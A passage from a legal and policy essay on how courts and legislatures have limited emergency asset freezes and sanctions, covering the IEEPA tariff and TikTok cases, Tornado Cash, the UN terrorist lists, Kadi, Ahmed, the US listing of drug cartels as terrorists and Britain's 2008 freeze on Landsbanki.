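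The appeal moved the case away from the question of purpose. On 29 August 2025 the Federal Circuit (2025), the appeals court for trade cases, ruled against both sets of tariffs, with four judges dissenting. It held that the words "regulate" and "importation" did not authorise tariffs "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". The Court of International Trade pointed out in a later order that its own opinion had left open whether the act could ever authorise a tariff. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, that was the main question.

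### *Learning Resources* and the verbs in the act

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources* by six votes to three on 20 February 2026, ruling only on which means the act allows. Chief Justice John Roberts mentions the words "deal with" when describing the statute but does not interpret them, and he never cites section 1701(b). The opinion therefore neither endorses nor rejects the trade court's view of purpose.

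Roberts started from the act's list of what a president may do to various dealings in foreign property: investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit them. None of these verbs ordinarily means to tax, and the government could not point to any federal statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in a separate opinion that the nine verbs and the 11 kinds of dealing they apply to make 99 possible actions, and that apart from the one in dispute, none of the other 98 raises revenue.

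The justices in the majority disagreed about how clear the statute had to be. Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize any executive power of vast economic or political importance. Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the passages on the doctrine are not binding precedent because only three justices joined them.

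Some of the government's evidence could have supported an argument about purpose. In its brief, the government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the federal deficit by $4 trillion, although Trump had not declared an emergency over the budget. A court applying section 1701(b) might have asked whether raising money had become one of the tariffs' real aims. Roberts used the figure only to show how large the claimed power was. He did not have to examine the president's motives, and a ruling about motives would probably have been harder to write and easier to evade.

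Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, made three main arguments for the tariffs:

- Congress copied the words "regulate" and "importation" into IEEPA two years after the *Yoshida* court had read them to cover Nixon's surcharge, so it must have known that they could include tariffs.
- In 1976 the Supreme Court had unanimously held that a president's power to "adjust" oil imports included charging fees on them.
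- Everyone agreed that the act lets a president ban all imports from China, so it would be odd if he could not charge one dollar on them instead.

The majority replied that one ruling by a specialised court had not settled the meaning of the words, and that the oil statute was broader and mentioned duties elsewhere. On the third point, it held that imposing a tariff is a different kind of power from imposing a ban, because a tariff raises money for the Treasury.

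The dissent's third argument is appealing, but it leaves out the government's incentives. Taxing imports brings in money, which gives a president a reason to keep the emergency going, while banning them raises no revenue and leaves him to face consumers who can't buy what they want. Allowing the more drastic ban but not the tax may therefore be a sensible way to limit an emergency power, whether or not Congress had that in mind.

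Kavanaugh's dissent cited the purpose clause, section 1701(b), along with the one-year expiry, the reports and the act's exemptions, to show that IEEPA "is not a blank check". But he did not explain how a court would enforce the clause, and the government had argued that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency at all.

The tariffs had stayed in force during the appeals. Kavanaugh warned that the government might have to refund billions of dollars to importers, some of whom had already passed the cost on to their customers. He also expected the decision to have limited effect, because other statutes allow many of the same tariffs. But those statutes require investigations or impose caps or time limits, which the president had avoided by using IEEPA.

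### TikTok and the exemption for information

The act also exempts some transactions, whatever the threat. A president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. Congress added this exemption in 1988, after customs officials had seized publications from countries under embargo. The Treasury interpreted it narrowly, and in 1994 Congress clarified that it covered all formats and media.

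In August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. He said the app could give the Chinese government access to Americans' personal data. He relied on an emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign threats to communications technology, so he did not need a new declaration. The Commerce Department then told app stores to stop offering TikTok from late September and other companies to stop hosting its traffic from November.

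Two federal judges blocked the ban before any of it took effect. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington suspended the app-store rule on 27 September, hours before it was due to start. In *Marland v. Trump*, brought by three people who made videos for the app, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania suspended the other restrictions on 30 October. Both judges found that the videos were probably informational materials. The government argued that it was regulating business services rather than the videos, but the exemption also covers indirect regulation, and a ban on the services would have stopped people from sharing the videos.

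Nichols accepted that there was ample evidence of a serious national security threat from China. His ruling did not depend on finding that Trump had a hidden purpose, because IEEPA does not allow a president to block information even for a good reason.

The rulings that blocked the order under the exemption were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the order in 2021 before the appeals courts had decided the issue. Congress, which the exemption did not bind, passed a separate law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

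### *Van Loon* and property that nobody owns

IEEPA also limits freezes to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. That limit decided *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The case concerned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency by mixing many users' deposits. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. The developers had made some of them immutable, so nobody, including the developers, could change them or switch them off.

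The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, designated Tornado Cash in August 2022. It said criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. The designation made it illegal for Americans to use the programs, even if they only wanted to keep their finances private, and six users sued.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users on 26 November 2024. Judge Don Willett wrote that property is something a person can own, and that owning a thing includes being able to keep others from using it. Nobody can do that with an immutable smart contract. Even after the designation, anyone with an internet connection, including North Korean hackers, could still use the programs. OFAC's regulations defined property to include contracts and services of any kind. The court held that the programs were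 not contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties, or services, because they were tools that ran without human effort.

As in the TikTok cases, no one disputed the government's purpose. Willett acknowledged that North Korean money laundering was a real problem and wrote that Congress would have to update the law. The ruling is narrow, because it does not protect smart contracts that someone can still control or stop OFAC from freezing cryptocurrency that belongs to a sanctioned person. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, more than two and a half years after adding it.

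### Did limits on means bind better?

Courts have clearly enforced the act's limits on means more effectively than its purpose clause. Judges used those limits to stop the tariffs, the TikTok ban and the designation of the Tornado Cash programs, under presidents of both parties. One ruling, on the drug tariffs, relied on the purpose clause, but higher courts replaced it with a ruling about means.

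This comparison is somewhat unfair to the purpose clause. Judges generally prefer to decide cases on the narrowest ground, and a judge who can rule on the meaning of "regulate" or "property" need not ask whether a measure really deals with a threat. The trade court's opinion shows that judges can answer that question when they have to. The clause may also prevent some misuse without any court case, because government lawyers have to connect each order to a declared threat before the president signs it.

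Limits on the means a president may use have also failed. In *Dames & Moore* the Supreme Court found that IEEPA did not authorise the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, a step he had taken as part of the deal that freed the hostages. It upheld the suspension anyway, as the Congressional Research Service explains, because it thought Congress had generally accepted broad presidential action in this field. The *Yoshida* court had similarly deferred to Nixon. Courts seem to enforce these limits less reliably when a ruling against the president would undo a diplomatic settlement.

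Timing also mattered. The government had announced the starting dates of the TikTok ban, so the companies and users could sue and get rulings before it did any damage. A freeze has to be sudden, or the owner will move the money. The owner can therefore challenge it only after losing access to the funds, and may have trouble paying a lawyer.

Limiting the methods a government can use also helps only when it misuses the act in an unusual way. Tariffs, video apps and ownerless software were at the edge of what the act covers, but freezing a foreigner's bank account is a core use of it. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine protected two American human rights advocates who wanted to keep working with the ICC's prosecutor, based on their constitutional right to free speech. A foreign judge living in The Hague probably can't make that argument. If an American bank freezes her savings, section 1701(b)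 is one of the few limits in the act that she could cite, and no appeals court appears to have used it to release anyone's money.

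## Terrorist-financing freezes and their spread to new targets

Governments have never agreed on what counts as terrorism, so the purpose of terrorist-financing freezes is less narrow than it appears. Since 2001 the UN Security Council has required every state to freeze terrorists' money but has let each state define terrorism for itself. The US government used its own definition in 2025 to freeze the assets of drug cartels. European and British courts struck down some terrorist-financing freezes, but the authorities found a new legal basis each time and kept most of the money frozen. Much of the spread to new targets was lawful, and came through new resolutions and statutes or through a definition left open from the start. Courts have found breaches less often, mostly because the procedure was unfair or the authorities lacked the legal power to act.

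### From one fugitive to a worldwide list

The first UN freeze was meant to make the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden. US prosecutors had indicted him over the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, and he was living in Afghanistan under Taliban protection. On 15 October 1999 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1267, which gave the Taliban until 14 November to surrender him. If they refused, all states had to freeze Taliban funds and ground Taliban aircraft. The freeze would end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had complied, according to the text in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999).

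Several delegates valued those limits. The American representative called the sanctions limited and very specifically targeted. China had asked the drafters to confine the text to fighting terrorism, and its delegate noted that the measures would stop immediately if the Taliban met the demand. Malaysia's delegate feared for ordinary Afghans and voted in favour "with a heavy heart".

The Taliban never handed bin Laden over, and the Council kept widening the freeze. In December 2000 Resolution 1333 extended it to bin Laden himself, al-Qaida and their associates. In January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power, Resolution 1390 dropped the link to Afghanistan, so the Council could list al-Qaida associates anywhere. The Council moved the Taliban to a separate list in 2011. In December 2015 it extended the al-Qaida freeze to Islamic State (ISIL) (ReliefWeb 2015), which then held large parts of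 Iraq and Syria.

All of this expansion was lawful, but the original condition for ending the freezes disappeared. The 1999 vote to put pressure on one regime over one fugitive helped start a permanent list of people all over the world. Bin Laden died in 2011, and no similar event would now end the al-Qaida and ISIL freezes.

### Getting on the UN list and off it

A state that wants to add someone to the al-Qaida and ISIL list sends the name and its reasons to a sanctions committee made up of all 15 Security Council members. If no member objects, the committee lists the person and every state must freeze their assets. The proposing state doesn't need a conviction or even a criminal charge, and the person has no chance to reply before being listed. The same committee decides on exemptions and removals, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1267/1989/2253 Islamic State in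 Iraq and the Levant* (2024).

For the first decade, a listed person who wanted to get off the list had to rely mainly on diplomacy. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine removal requests, and in 2011 it gave the office's recommendations more weight. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Council.

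The office's work up to September 2024 is the subject of a report by the Ombudsperson at the time, Malanjum (2024), in *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*. The case of Yassine Chekkouri shows how long a successful request takes:

1. His request went to the committee in June 2023, and states had six months to supply information.
2. The Ombudsperson then spent four months in dialogue with him and the relevant governments, and sent the committee a report in April 2024.
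3. He presented the report to the committee in June, and the committee removed Chekkouri's name in late August.

Chekkouri's assets stayed frozen for 14 months after his request reached the committee. Of the 102 requests that had gone through the whole process since the office opened, the committee granted 71 and refused 31.

A success rate of about 70 percent does not prove that the list is full of mistakes. People with good cases are more likely to apply, and the Ombudsperson asks whether there is a sufficient basis for the listing now, not whether the original decision was right. A man who financed al-Qaida in 2002 can come off the list because he has since cut his ties. Still, Malanjum wrote that some reviews may find there was no adequate evidence of a link even at the start, because nobody had heard the person's side at the time of the listing. He also suspected that the number of applications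 was low partly because listed people did not know about his office.

The Ombudsperson has no power to make governments explain themselves. In the two cases completed in the six months before the report, seven states did not reply to his requests. He complained that the office lacked full autonomy within the UN and that a shortage of money threatened his interviews with petitioners, which he considered critical to judging their credibility.

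A government with enough influence can bypass this process. In November 2025 the Security Council removed Ahmed al-Sharaa, Syria's interim president, and his interior minister from its sanctions list by its own resolution, as Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Counter-Terrorism* records. Al-Sharaa had once led al-Qaida's branch in Syria. There were obvious diplomatic reasons to deal with him as a head of state, but an ordinary petitioner has no such advantage.

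### *Kadi* and the review of UN listings in Europe

The Security Council had created the Ombudsperson partly in response to a case in the European courts. In October 2001 the sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his European assets by adding him to a regulation. He received neither the reasons nor the evidence. A lower EU court dismissed his challenge in 2005, reasoning that the freeze was in substance a Security Council decision, which it could review only against the most basic norms of international law.

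The European Court of Justice reversed that decision in September 2008, in *Kadi and Al Barakaat v Council and Commission*. It accepted that it could not review the UN resolution, but held that every EU law must respect fundamental rights, including a regulation that carries out such a resolution. It found that the EU had infringed Kadi's right to be heard, his right to effective judicial review and, in the circumstances, his right to property, and it annulled the freeze as it applied to him.

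But Kadi's assets stayed frozen. The Court left the regulation in effect for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure, because immediate annulment might have let him move the assets before a lawful freeze was in place. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply, and listed him again in November 2008.

Kadi sued again and won in 2010. The UN committee removed him from its list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him, following a review by the Ombudsperson. In July 2013 the European Court of Justice dismissed the appeals against his second victory. It held that a court must check whether at least one of the stated reasons for a listing has a sufficient factual basis. Kadi had denied the allegations, and the EU authorities had produced no evidence to support them.

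The ruling mattered to later applicants because it required EU authorities to produce evidence that a court could examine. It was of little practical use to Kadi, since the UN had already removed him from its list. He also lost in the United States, where the Treasury had listed him separately. In March 2012 a federal judge in Washington upheld that listing under the deferential standard American courts apply to such decisions.

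The two *Kadi* rulings were about proof and fair procedure. Nobody doubted that stopping al-Qaida's financiers was a proper purpose for the freeze, but the parties disputed whether Kadi was one of them. A purpose limit cannot resolve that dispute unless the law also sets a condition for freezing assets that someone has to prove.

### Resolution 1373 and the missing definition

On 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council created a second kind of freeze. Resolution 1267 had led to a UN list of those whose money states had to freeze, but Resolution 1373 has none. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* (2001) orders all states to "freeze without delay" the funds of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, take part in them or facilitate them, as well as the funds of companies those people own or control and of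 anyone acting on their behalf.

The resolution never defines a terrorist act. States had argued over a definition for decades, largely over whether it should cover national liberation movements and the conduct of armies, and a resolution that included one would probably not have passed that month. Without a definition, a government could comply by freezing the money of anyone it classed as a terrorist under its own law.

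The Council set up a committee to monitor compliance and gave states 90 days to report to it on what they had done. Because the committee's job was to see that states implemented the resolution, a government that froze too little had more to explain than one that froze too much. The resolution has no end date and creates no procedure for challenging a freeze. The Ombudsperson cannot help either, because that office covers only the al-Qaida and ISIL list.

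One paragraph of the resolution notes "with concern the close connection" between international terrorism and organised crime, drugs and money laundering. It calls for better coordination against them but does not extend the duty to freeze, so a state that freezes a drug gang's assets as terrorist property has to rely on its own definition of terrorism.

### *Ahmed v HM Treasury*

The British government carried out both resolutions through executive orders under the United Nations Act 1946, which lets ministers make orders that are "necessary or expedient" to give effect to the Security Council's decisions. Parliament does not debate such orders or vote on them. The freezes under these orders did not depend on the separate freezing power that Parliament gave the Treasury in 2001, which the Treasury used against an Icelandic bank in 2008.

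People whose assets the Treasury froze under the orders needed a Treasury licence to spend money, even on ordinary living costs. Lord Hope, one of the judges in the case that followed, described them as "effectively prisoners of the state". Most of those who sued were British residents with no conviction for a terrorist offence.

In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court ruled against the government in *Ahmed v HM Treasury*. The order that implemented Resolution 1373 allowed the Treasury to freeze a person's assets if it had reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in terrorism. The resolution covers only people who commit, attempt or facilitate terrorist acts, so a freeze based on suspicion alone went further than the resolution required. The 1946 act therefore did not authorise it. The judges thought that only Parliament could approve such a serious interference with people's rights. By a majority,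 they also quashed the part of the other order that automatically froze the assets of anyone on the UN list, because it gave those people no effective way to challenge their listing in court.

The government asked the Court to suspend the effect of its judgment, but the Court refused on 4 February. Six days later Parliament passed a temporary act that treated the quashed terrorism orders as valid, both for the period before the judgment and until the end of the year. Freezes on people on the UN list continued under the EU's regulation. As a result, hardly anyone regained the use of their money for more than a few days.

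In December 2010 the UK Parliament replaced the temporary act with a permanent one, the *Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010*. Its long title covers people "believed or suspected to be, or to have been, involved in terrorist activities", and the act set separate thresholds for suspicion and belief. The Treasury could still freeze assets on reasonable suspicion, but only for 30 days. To freeze them for longer, it had to reasonably believe that the person was or had been involved in terrorism, and to consider the freeze necessary to protect the public. The act also provided for appeals to a court and for regular independent review.

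Parliament would probably not have made these improvements without the ruling, and they lasted ten years. When the United Kingdom left the EU's sanctions system at the end of 2020, the government repealed the freezing part of the 2010 act and brought into force a general sanctions law, the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018. The 2018 act again lets ministers list someone on "reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement. This time Parliament had approved the lower threshold, so the objection that had succeeded in *Ahmed* was no longer available.

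### Executive Order 13224 and its chain of supporters

The United States had its own terrorist freeze five days before Resolution 1373. President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13224 on 23 September 2001, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It declared an emergency over "grave acts of terrorism and threats of terrorism committed by foreign terrorists", including the attacks of 11 September. Unlike the UN resolution, the order defines its subject. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 13224* (2001), terrorism is an activity that involves a violent act, or one dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. The act must also appear to be intended to do one of three things:

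- intimidate or coerce a civilian population
- influence a government's policy by intimidation or coercion
- affect a government's conduct by mass destruction, assassination, kidnapping or hostage-taking

The drafters were thinking of al-Qaida, but their definition requires no political, religious or ideological motive. A criminal gang that kills shopkeepers to frighten a town into silence arguably meets it, whatever its reasons.

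The definition also applies directly only to the first people listed. The Secretary of State could list foreigners who had committed terrorist acts, or who posed a significant risk of committing them, if those acts threatened Americans or US security, foreign policy or the economy. The Treasury could then list anyone who gave those people money, goods or services, then anyone who supported those supporters, and so on. The Treasury doesn't have to show that any of these supporters did anything violent, and they don't have to be foreigners, so it could list an American charity.

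Officials need relatively little evidence to list someone. In a memorandum reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Special Designation and Blocking Memorandum*, the Treasury found "reason to believe" that the people named met the order's criteria. The order requires no advance warning, on the ground that people can move funds "instantaneously". A listed person may ask the Treasury to reconsider or may sue, but the government can show the judge classified evidence that the person never sees.

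President Trump amended Executive Order 13224 in September 2019. In *Modernization of Executive Order 13224*, Secretary of State Pompeo (2019) called this the most significant update of the government's terrorist-listing powers since the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. The amended order lets officials list the leaders of a listed group and people who have trained with one, without proof that they took part in an attack. It also lets the Treasury cut a foreign bank off from the American banking system for knowingly handling a significant transaction for anyone on the list. A foreign bank may therefore drop a customer whom its own government has never accused of anything.

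The 2019 amendment also ended a separate 1995 emergency over terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process, and moved the people still listed under it to the 2001 order. It narrowed the power in one respect, by no longer covering people "otherwise associated with" a listed person. A federal judge in California had found that phrase unconstitutionally vague in 2006, and the Treasury had then defined it more tightly by regulation. The change probably protected few people, because material support remained a ground for listing.

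The Treasury still uses the order for its original purpose. On 2 October 2026 it added people linked to Hamas to its sanctions list. OFAC's *Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026) describes the action as targeting a major financing network.

### Drug cartels as terrorists

The order's largest change of target began on 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, when a new order on international drug cartels and gangs gave the Secretary of State 14 days to recommend which of them to list as terrorists. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14157* (2025) gives three reasons for treating cartels as more than ordinary organised crime: they had links with terrorist groups and hostile governments abroad, behaved like insurgents, and had infiltrated governments across the Western Hemisphere.

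None of these three reasons appears in the 2001 definition of terrorism. A smuggler can infiltrate a government by bribing a minister, for example, without terrorising anyone. The order comes closer to the definition where it accuses the cartels of using "assassination, terror, rape, and brute force" to control nearly all illegal traffic across the southern border, and describes them as quasi-governmental in parts of Mexico. An organisation that murders mayors and journalists so that officials will leave it alone is plausibly coercing a government. The definition therefore gives a reasonable basis for listing the most violent cartels, even if few people in 2001 would have expected it.

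Trump also declared a new emergency over the cartels, as the parent statute requires, but the new order did not itself freeze any assets. It directed officials to list the groups under the 2001 order, so they still had to find that each group met that order's definition.

On 20 February 2025 the US State Department listed eight groups as both "Specially Designated Global Terrorists" and "Foreign Terrorist Organizations". The department's *Designation of International Cartels* (2025) names six Mexican cartels, including those of Sinaloa and Jalisco, and two gangs, Tren de Aragua from Venezuela and Mara Salvatrucha (MS-13). The first label, under the 2001 order, subjected the groups to an asset freeze. The second, under immigration law, also made anyone who knowingly gives them material support liable to prosecution. The department's legal notice for the second label, *Foreign Terrorist Organization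 Designations of Tren de Aragua, Mara Salvatrucha* (2025), relies on a "sufficient factual basis" in administrative records, which the notice doesn't reproduce.

Several of these groups were already subject to asset freezes, so the government didn't need a terrorism label to block their money. A table by K2 Integrity, a consultancy, shows that the Treasury had sanctioned the Sinaloa cartel as a drug trafficker, MS-13 as a criminal organisation in 2013, and Tren de Aragua in July 2024. The terrorism label mainly added the threat of prosecution for supporters and the risk for foreign banks. It was also useful for immigration enforcement, because the January order required officials to prepare for possible use of the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime deportation law, and to "expedite the removal" of people covered by the new listings.

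The list has grown quickly since then. Fox News' *Trump admin's list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist' groups in Latin America expands* (2026) counted 21 Latin American groups on it by 11 September 2026, the latest being Los Tiguerones, a gang from Ecuador. Israel National News' *Trump expanding foreign terror organization list*, which relies on a television report, counts 22, adding Los Lorenzanas, a Guatemalan family clan. These are press counts, and they leave out groups that are subject to a freeze but do not have the second label, such as Los Huistas and Los Mendoza, also from Guatemala (Lee, *US declares three Guatemalan gangs to be terrorist groups, imposes sanctions*).

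The government's reasons have also moved further from the 2001 order's definition of terrorism, which requires a violent or dangerous act that appears intended to coerce. Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained the Guatemalan listings as a way of "keeping illicit drugs off our streets" and cutting off the revenue of "violent narcoterrorists", and he accused the groups of corrupting Guatemala's institutions. Neither drug trafficking nor corruption meets that definition on its own. The State Department may have evidence of violence that does, since one of the groups is known for violent land grabs, but its public explanation emphasises drugs.

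The State Department added another new category besides drug gangs in November 2025, when it listed four European groups, one German, one Italian and two Greek, which it described as violent Antifa organisations. Left-wing militants who attack people or plant bombs for political ends fit the ordinary idea of terrorism better than drug cartels do, though the order had been aimed mainly at al-Qaida and similar groups.

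No court appears to have decided whether the cartels fit the 2001 definition of terrorism, and a cartel leader is unlikely to go to Washington to contest his listing. A challenge may eventually come from someone further down the chain of support. A farmer who pays protection money in a town under cartel control is giving a listed group financial support, at least on the wording of the order. The Treasury may have no interest in listing him, but he depends on its restraint, because once the cartel is listed, he can be listed for supporting it even if his own conduct does not meet the definition of terrorism.

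This expansion needed no new statute, and no court has called it a breach. The cartel listings are best described as growth through an open definition, and they show the risk of defining terrorism only by violence and intent to intimidate. Many kinds of criminals can meet that test, so choosing which of them to list is largely a political decision.

### Charities, critics and the Financial Action Task Force

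Charities are exposed to these powers because they move money to places where armed groups operate. The parent statute normally stops a president from blocking donations, such as food and medicine, meant to relieve suffering, but Bush used an exception to ban such donations for anyone listed under his order. The Security Council, by contrast, made a humanitarian exemption from the al-Qaida and ISIL freeze permanent in December 2024.

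In 2004 the US Treasury froze the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Islamic charity in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that the Treasury had violated the charity's constitutional rights by failing to give it adequate notice of the reasons and by freezing its assets without a warrant. The court still upheld the listing because it considered the evidence of support for terrorists sufficient. As in *Kadi*, the breach was procedural, and the court did not find that the government had used the power for a forbidden purpose.

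Serbia's case concerned bank records rather than a freeze. In July 2020 journalists revealed that its anti-money-laundering office had asked banks for the transactions of 20 individuals and 37 organisations. Many were human rights groups, investigative reporters or other critics of the government. Serbian law allowed the office to demand such data when it had reason to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. Officials said the request was routine and meant to assess how terrorists might exploit the non-profit sector.

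This explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of names. To understand the risks across the whole sector, the office would presumably have sampled it or started with groups that send money to conflict zones. If it suspected these 57 in particular, it gave no public reason. UN human rights experts said that Serbia was misusing its anti-terrorism law to intimidate critics. No court or auditor appears to have ruled on the request, so the claim of abuse, though strong, remains an allegation.

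In December 2020 Turkey's parliament passed Law 7262, whose title refers to financing weapons of mass destruction. Only a few of its 43 articles deal with that subject. Others increase inspections of associations and restrict online fundraising. The law also lets the interior minister suspend an association's officials if prosecutors have charged them with terrorism offences, and in some cases halt the association's work until a court decides. Requiring a charge is a weak safeguard, because Turkish prosecutors have brought terrorism charges against many journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. The law still counts as a lawful expansion of powers rather than a breach of a purpose limit, because parliament enacted it.

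The Turkish government said it was carrying out UN resolutions and correcting faults that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had found in 2019. The FATF is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot make law, but it keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat those countries with caution. This gives governments a strong incentive to pass whatever they think will satisfy the FATF's assessors. It also lets them use the FATF as an excuse for laws they wanted anyway.

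The FATF had helped to create this problem. In Recommendation 8, which dates from October 2001, it told states to review their laws on non-profit organisations, and for years it described these organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorists. It dropped that description in 2016. In 2021, after complaints about Serbia, Turkey and other countries, it began to study the unintended effects of its standards and recognised undue targeting of non-profits as one of them.

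The FATF treated the two governments mildly. Serbia had left the grey list in 2019, and the FATF did not put it back on over the request for bank data. Turkey went on the list in October 2021, mainly because its controls on money laundering and terrorist financing were too weak. The FATF urged Turkey to make sure that its supervision of non-profits did not disrupt or discourage legitimate activity, but did not require it to repeal Law 7262 to get off the list. Turkey came off in June 2024.

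The FATF revised Recommendation 8 in late 2023. States are now supposed to identify which non-profits are at risk of terrorist abuse and apply "focused, proportionate and risk-based" measures only to those. The measures must not unduly disrupt or discourage legitimate charitable work. A government that puts every association under the same heavy supervision can no longer plausibly claim that the FATF requires it.

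The revision takes away an excuse but gives the groups no remedy. A Serbian journalist cannot get a ruling from the FATF on whether officials may read her bank records. The FATF's assessors visit a country once every several years, and a low rating on one of the 40 recommendations rarely puts a country on the grey list by itself. A government that wants to watch its critics may decide to accept the criticism.

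## The British freeze on Landsbanki under a 2001 anti-terrorism act

In October 2008, the British Treasury used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank. Unlike American officials, who had to classify drug cartels as terrorists before freezing their money under a terrorism order, the Treasury did not have to classify anyone as a terrorist. Critics called the freeze a misuse of an anti-terrorism law. Parliament did pass the act to fight terrorism, as its title suggests, but the freezing power itself doesn't mention terrorism. A member of the House of Lords had warned in 2001 that the power was far too wide.

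### The order of 8 October 2008

Landsbanki had taken deposits from British savers through Icesave, an online savings business it ran as a UK branch. On 7 October 2008 the Icelandic government took over the bank, which went into receivership. According to the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Merits of Statutory Instruments Twenty-Ninth Report*, Iceland had guaranteed everyone's deposits at branches in Iceland, but not those of savers overseas.

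The Treasury made its freezing order at 10:00 the next morning. The order took effect at 10:10 and reached Parliament at noon. Ministers are supposed to give Parliament such orders at least 21 days before they take effect. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) explains that the bank's British assets would probably have changed significantly within 21 days. The concern was reasonable, since three weeks' notice would have given the bank time to move its money.

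*The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) covered Landsbanki, the Central Bank of Iceland, Iceland's financial regulator, the committee running the receivership, and the Government of Iceland. It froze all of Landsbanki's funds, but it froze the Icelandic authorities' funds only where they related to the bank. The freeze applied to everyone in the UK and to British nationals and companies abroad, and anyone who violated it could go to prison for up to two years. The Treasury could license exceptions.

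Press reports put the frozen sum at about four billion, but some give it in pounds and others in dollars. JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* gave it as "nearly $4 billion". A pound was then worth about $1.70. The amount remains uncertain because neither the order nor the Treasury's memorandum includes a figure.

The Treasury used a different law, the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, for two other Icelandic-owned banks, both of them British companies. It transferred the retail deposits of Heritable, owned by Landsbanki, and Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander, owned by another Icelandic bank, Kaupthing, to the Dutch-owned bank ING Direct. Icesave was a branch with no British company behind it, which is probably why the Treasury used the 2001 act.

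British officials also wanted Landsbanki's assets to fetch a good price, because British savers and councils were among its creditors. On 13 October, five days after the freeze began, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Alistair Darling, announced that the Bank of England would lend Landsbanki up to £100 million.

On 20 October the Treasury amended the order. In its note to *The Landsbanki Freezing (Amendment) Order 2008* (2008), it called the changes minor, and most were. The note omits one addition, a statement that the Treasury believed each listed body had harmed the British economy or was likely to. The act requires such a belief about anyone listed, apart from helpers. The original order had referred more loosely to "certain persons", so the Treasury's lawyers may have noticed a gap.

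According to WordDisk's *Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008*, both Houses of Parliament approved the order on 28 October, 20 days after it took effect and within the 28 days the act allows. The Treasury lifted the freeze in June 2009, well before the two-year limit. In a statement by Landsbanki (2009), the committee winding up the bank welcomed this as a step towards selling its assets "at maximum value".

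### What sections 4 to 8 require

Part 2 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* has no purpose-limitation clause. Section 4 allows a freeze in response to foreign action that harms the UK's economy "or part of it", or that threatens British lives or property. The action does not have to be terrorism or even a crime, and whoever takes it need not intend harm.

Section 5 restricts who can be listed, but it defines funds as "financial assets and economic benefits of any kind". People listed for helping those responsible can be British. Section 6 leaves further details, such as licences, to a schedule. Section 7 requires the Treasury to keep each order under review, but doesn't specify how often or give anyone else a role. Section 8 sets the two-year limit. The Treasury doesn't need a judge's permission for a freeze. It must consult another minister if it relies on a threat to life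 or property, but not if it relies on harm to the economy.

Landsbanki and the Icelandic authorities were foreign, so the legal question was whether the Treasury had reason to believe that they had harmed the British economy or were likely to. The Treasury's papers were not entirely consistent on this. The memorandum stated as fact that Iceland had acted to use the bank's assets "to protect only Icelandic savers", but the attached impact assessment stated that the Icelandic authorities had not indicated how they would treat overseas creditors. The second statement is weaker, but it may have been enough, because the act also covers action that is only likely.

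The Treasury also had to justify treating harm to creditors as harm to the economy. The words "or part of it" made this easier, since many households, charities and local councils stood to lose their savings. A judge might still have asked for evidence of wider damage. The freeze was at least arguably lawful, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

### Iceland's complaint and the Treasury's defence

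Icelanders objected strongly to being associated with terrorists. According to a report on the Government of Iceland's website, the British Treasury put Landsbanki on the same list as al-Qaida and the Taliban on its own website. The list also briefly included the Central Bank of Iceland and other Icelandic institutions. The Treasury may have had an innocent reason, since banks find it convenient to check a single list of everyone whose assets they must freeze. But a foreign bank that saw Iceland's central bank on that list might well have refused its payments before checking the legal basis for the listing.

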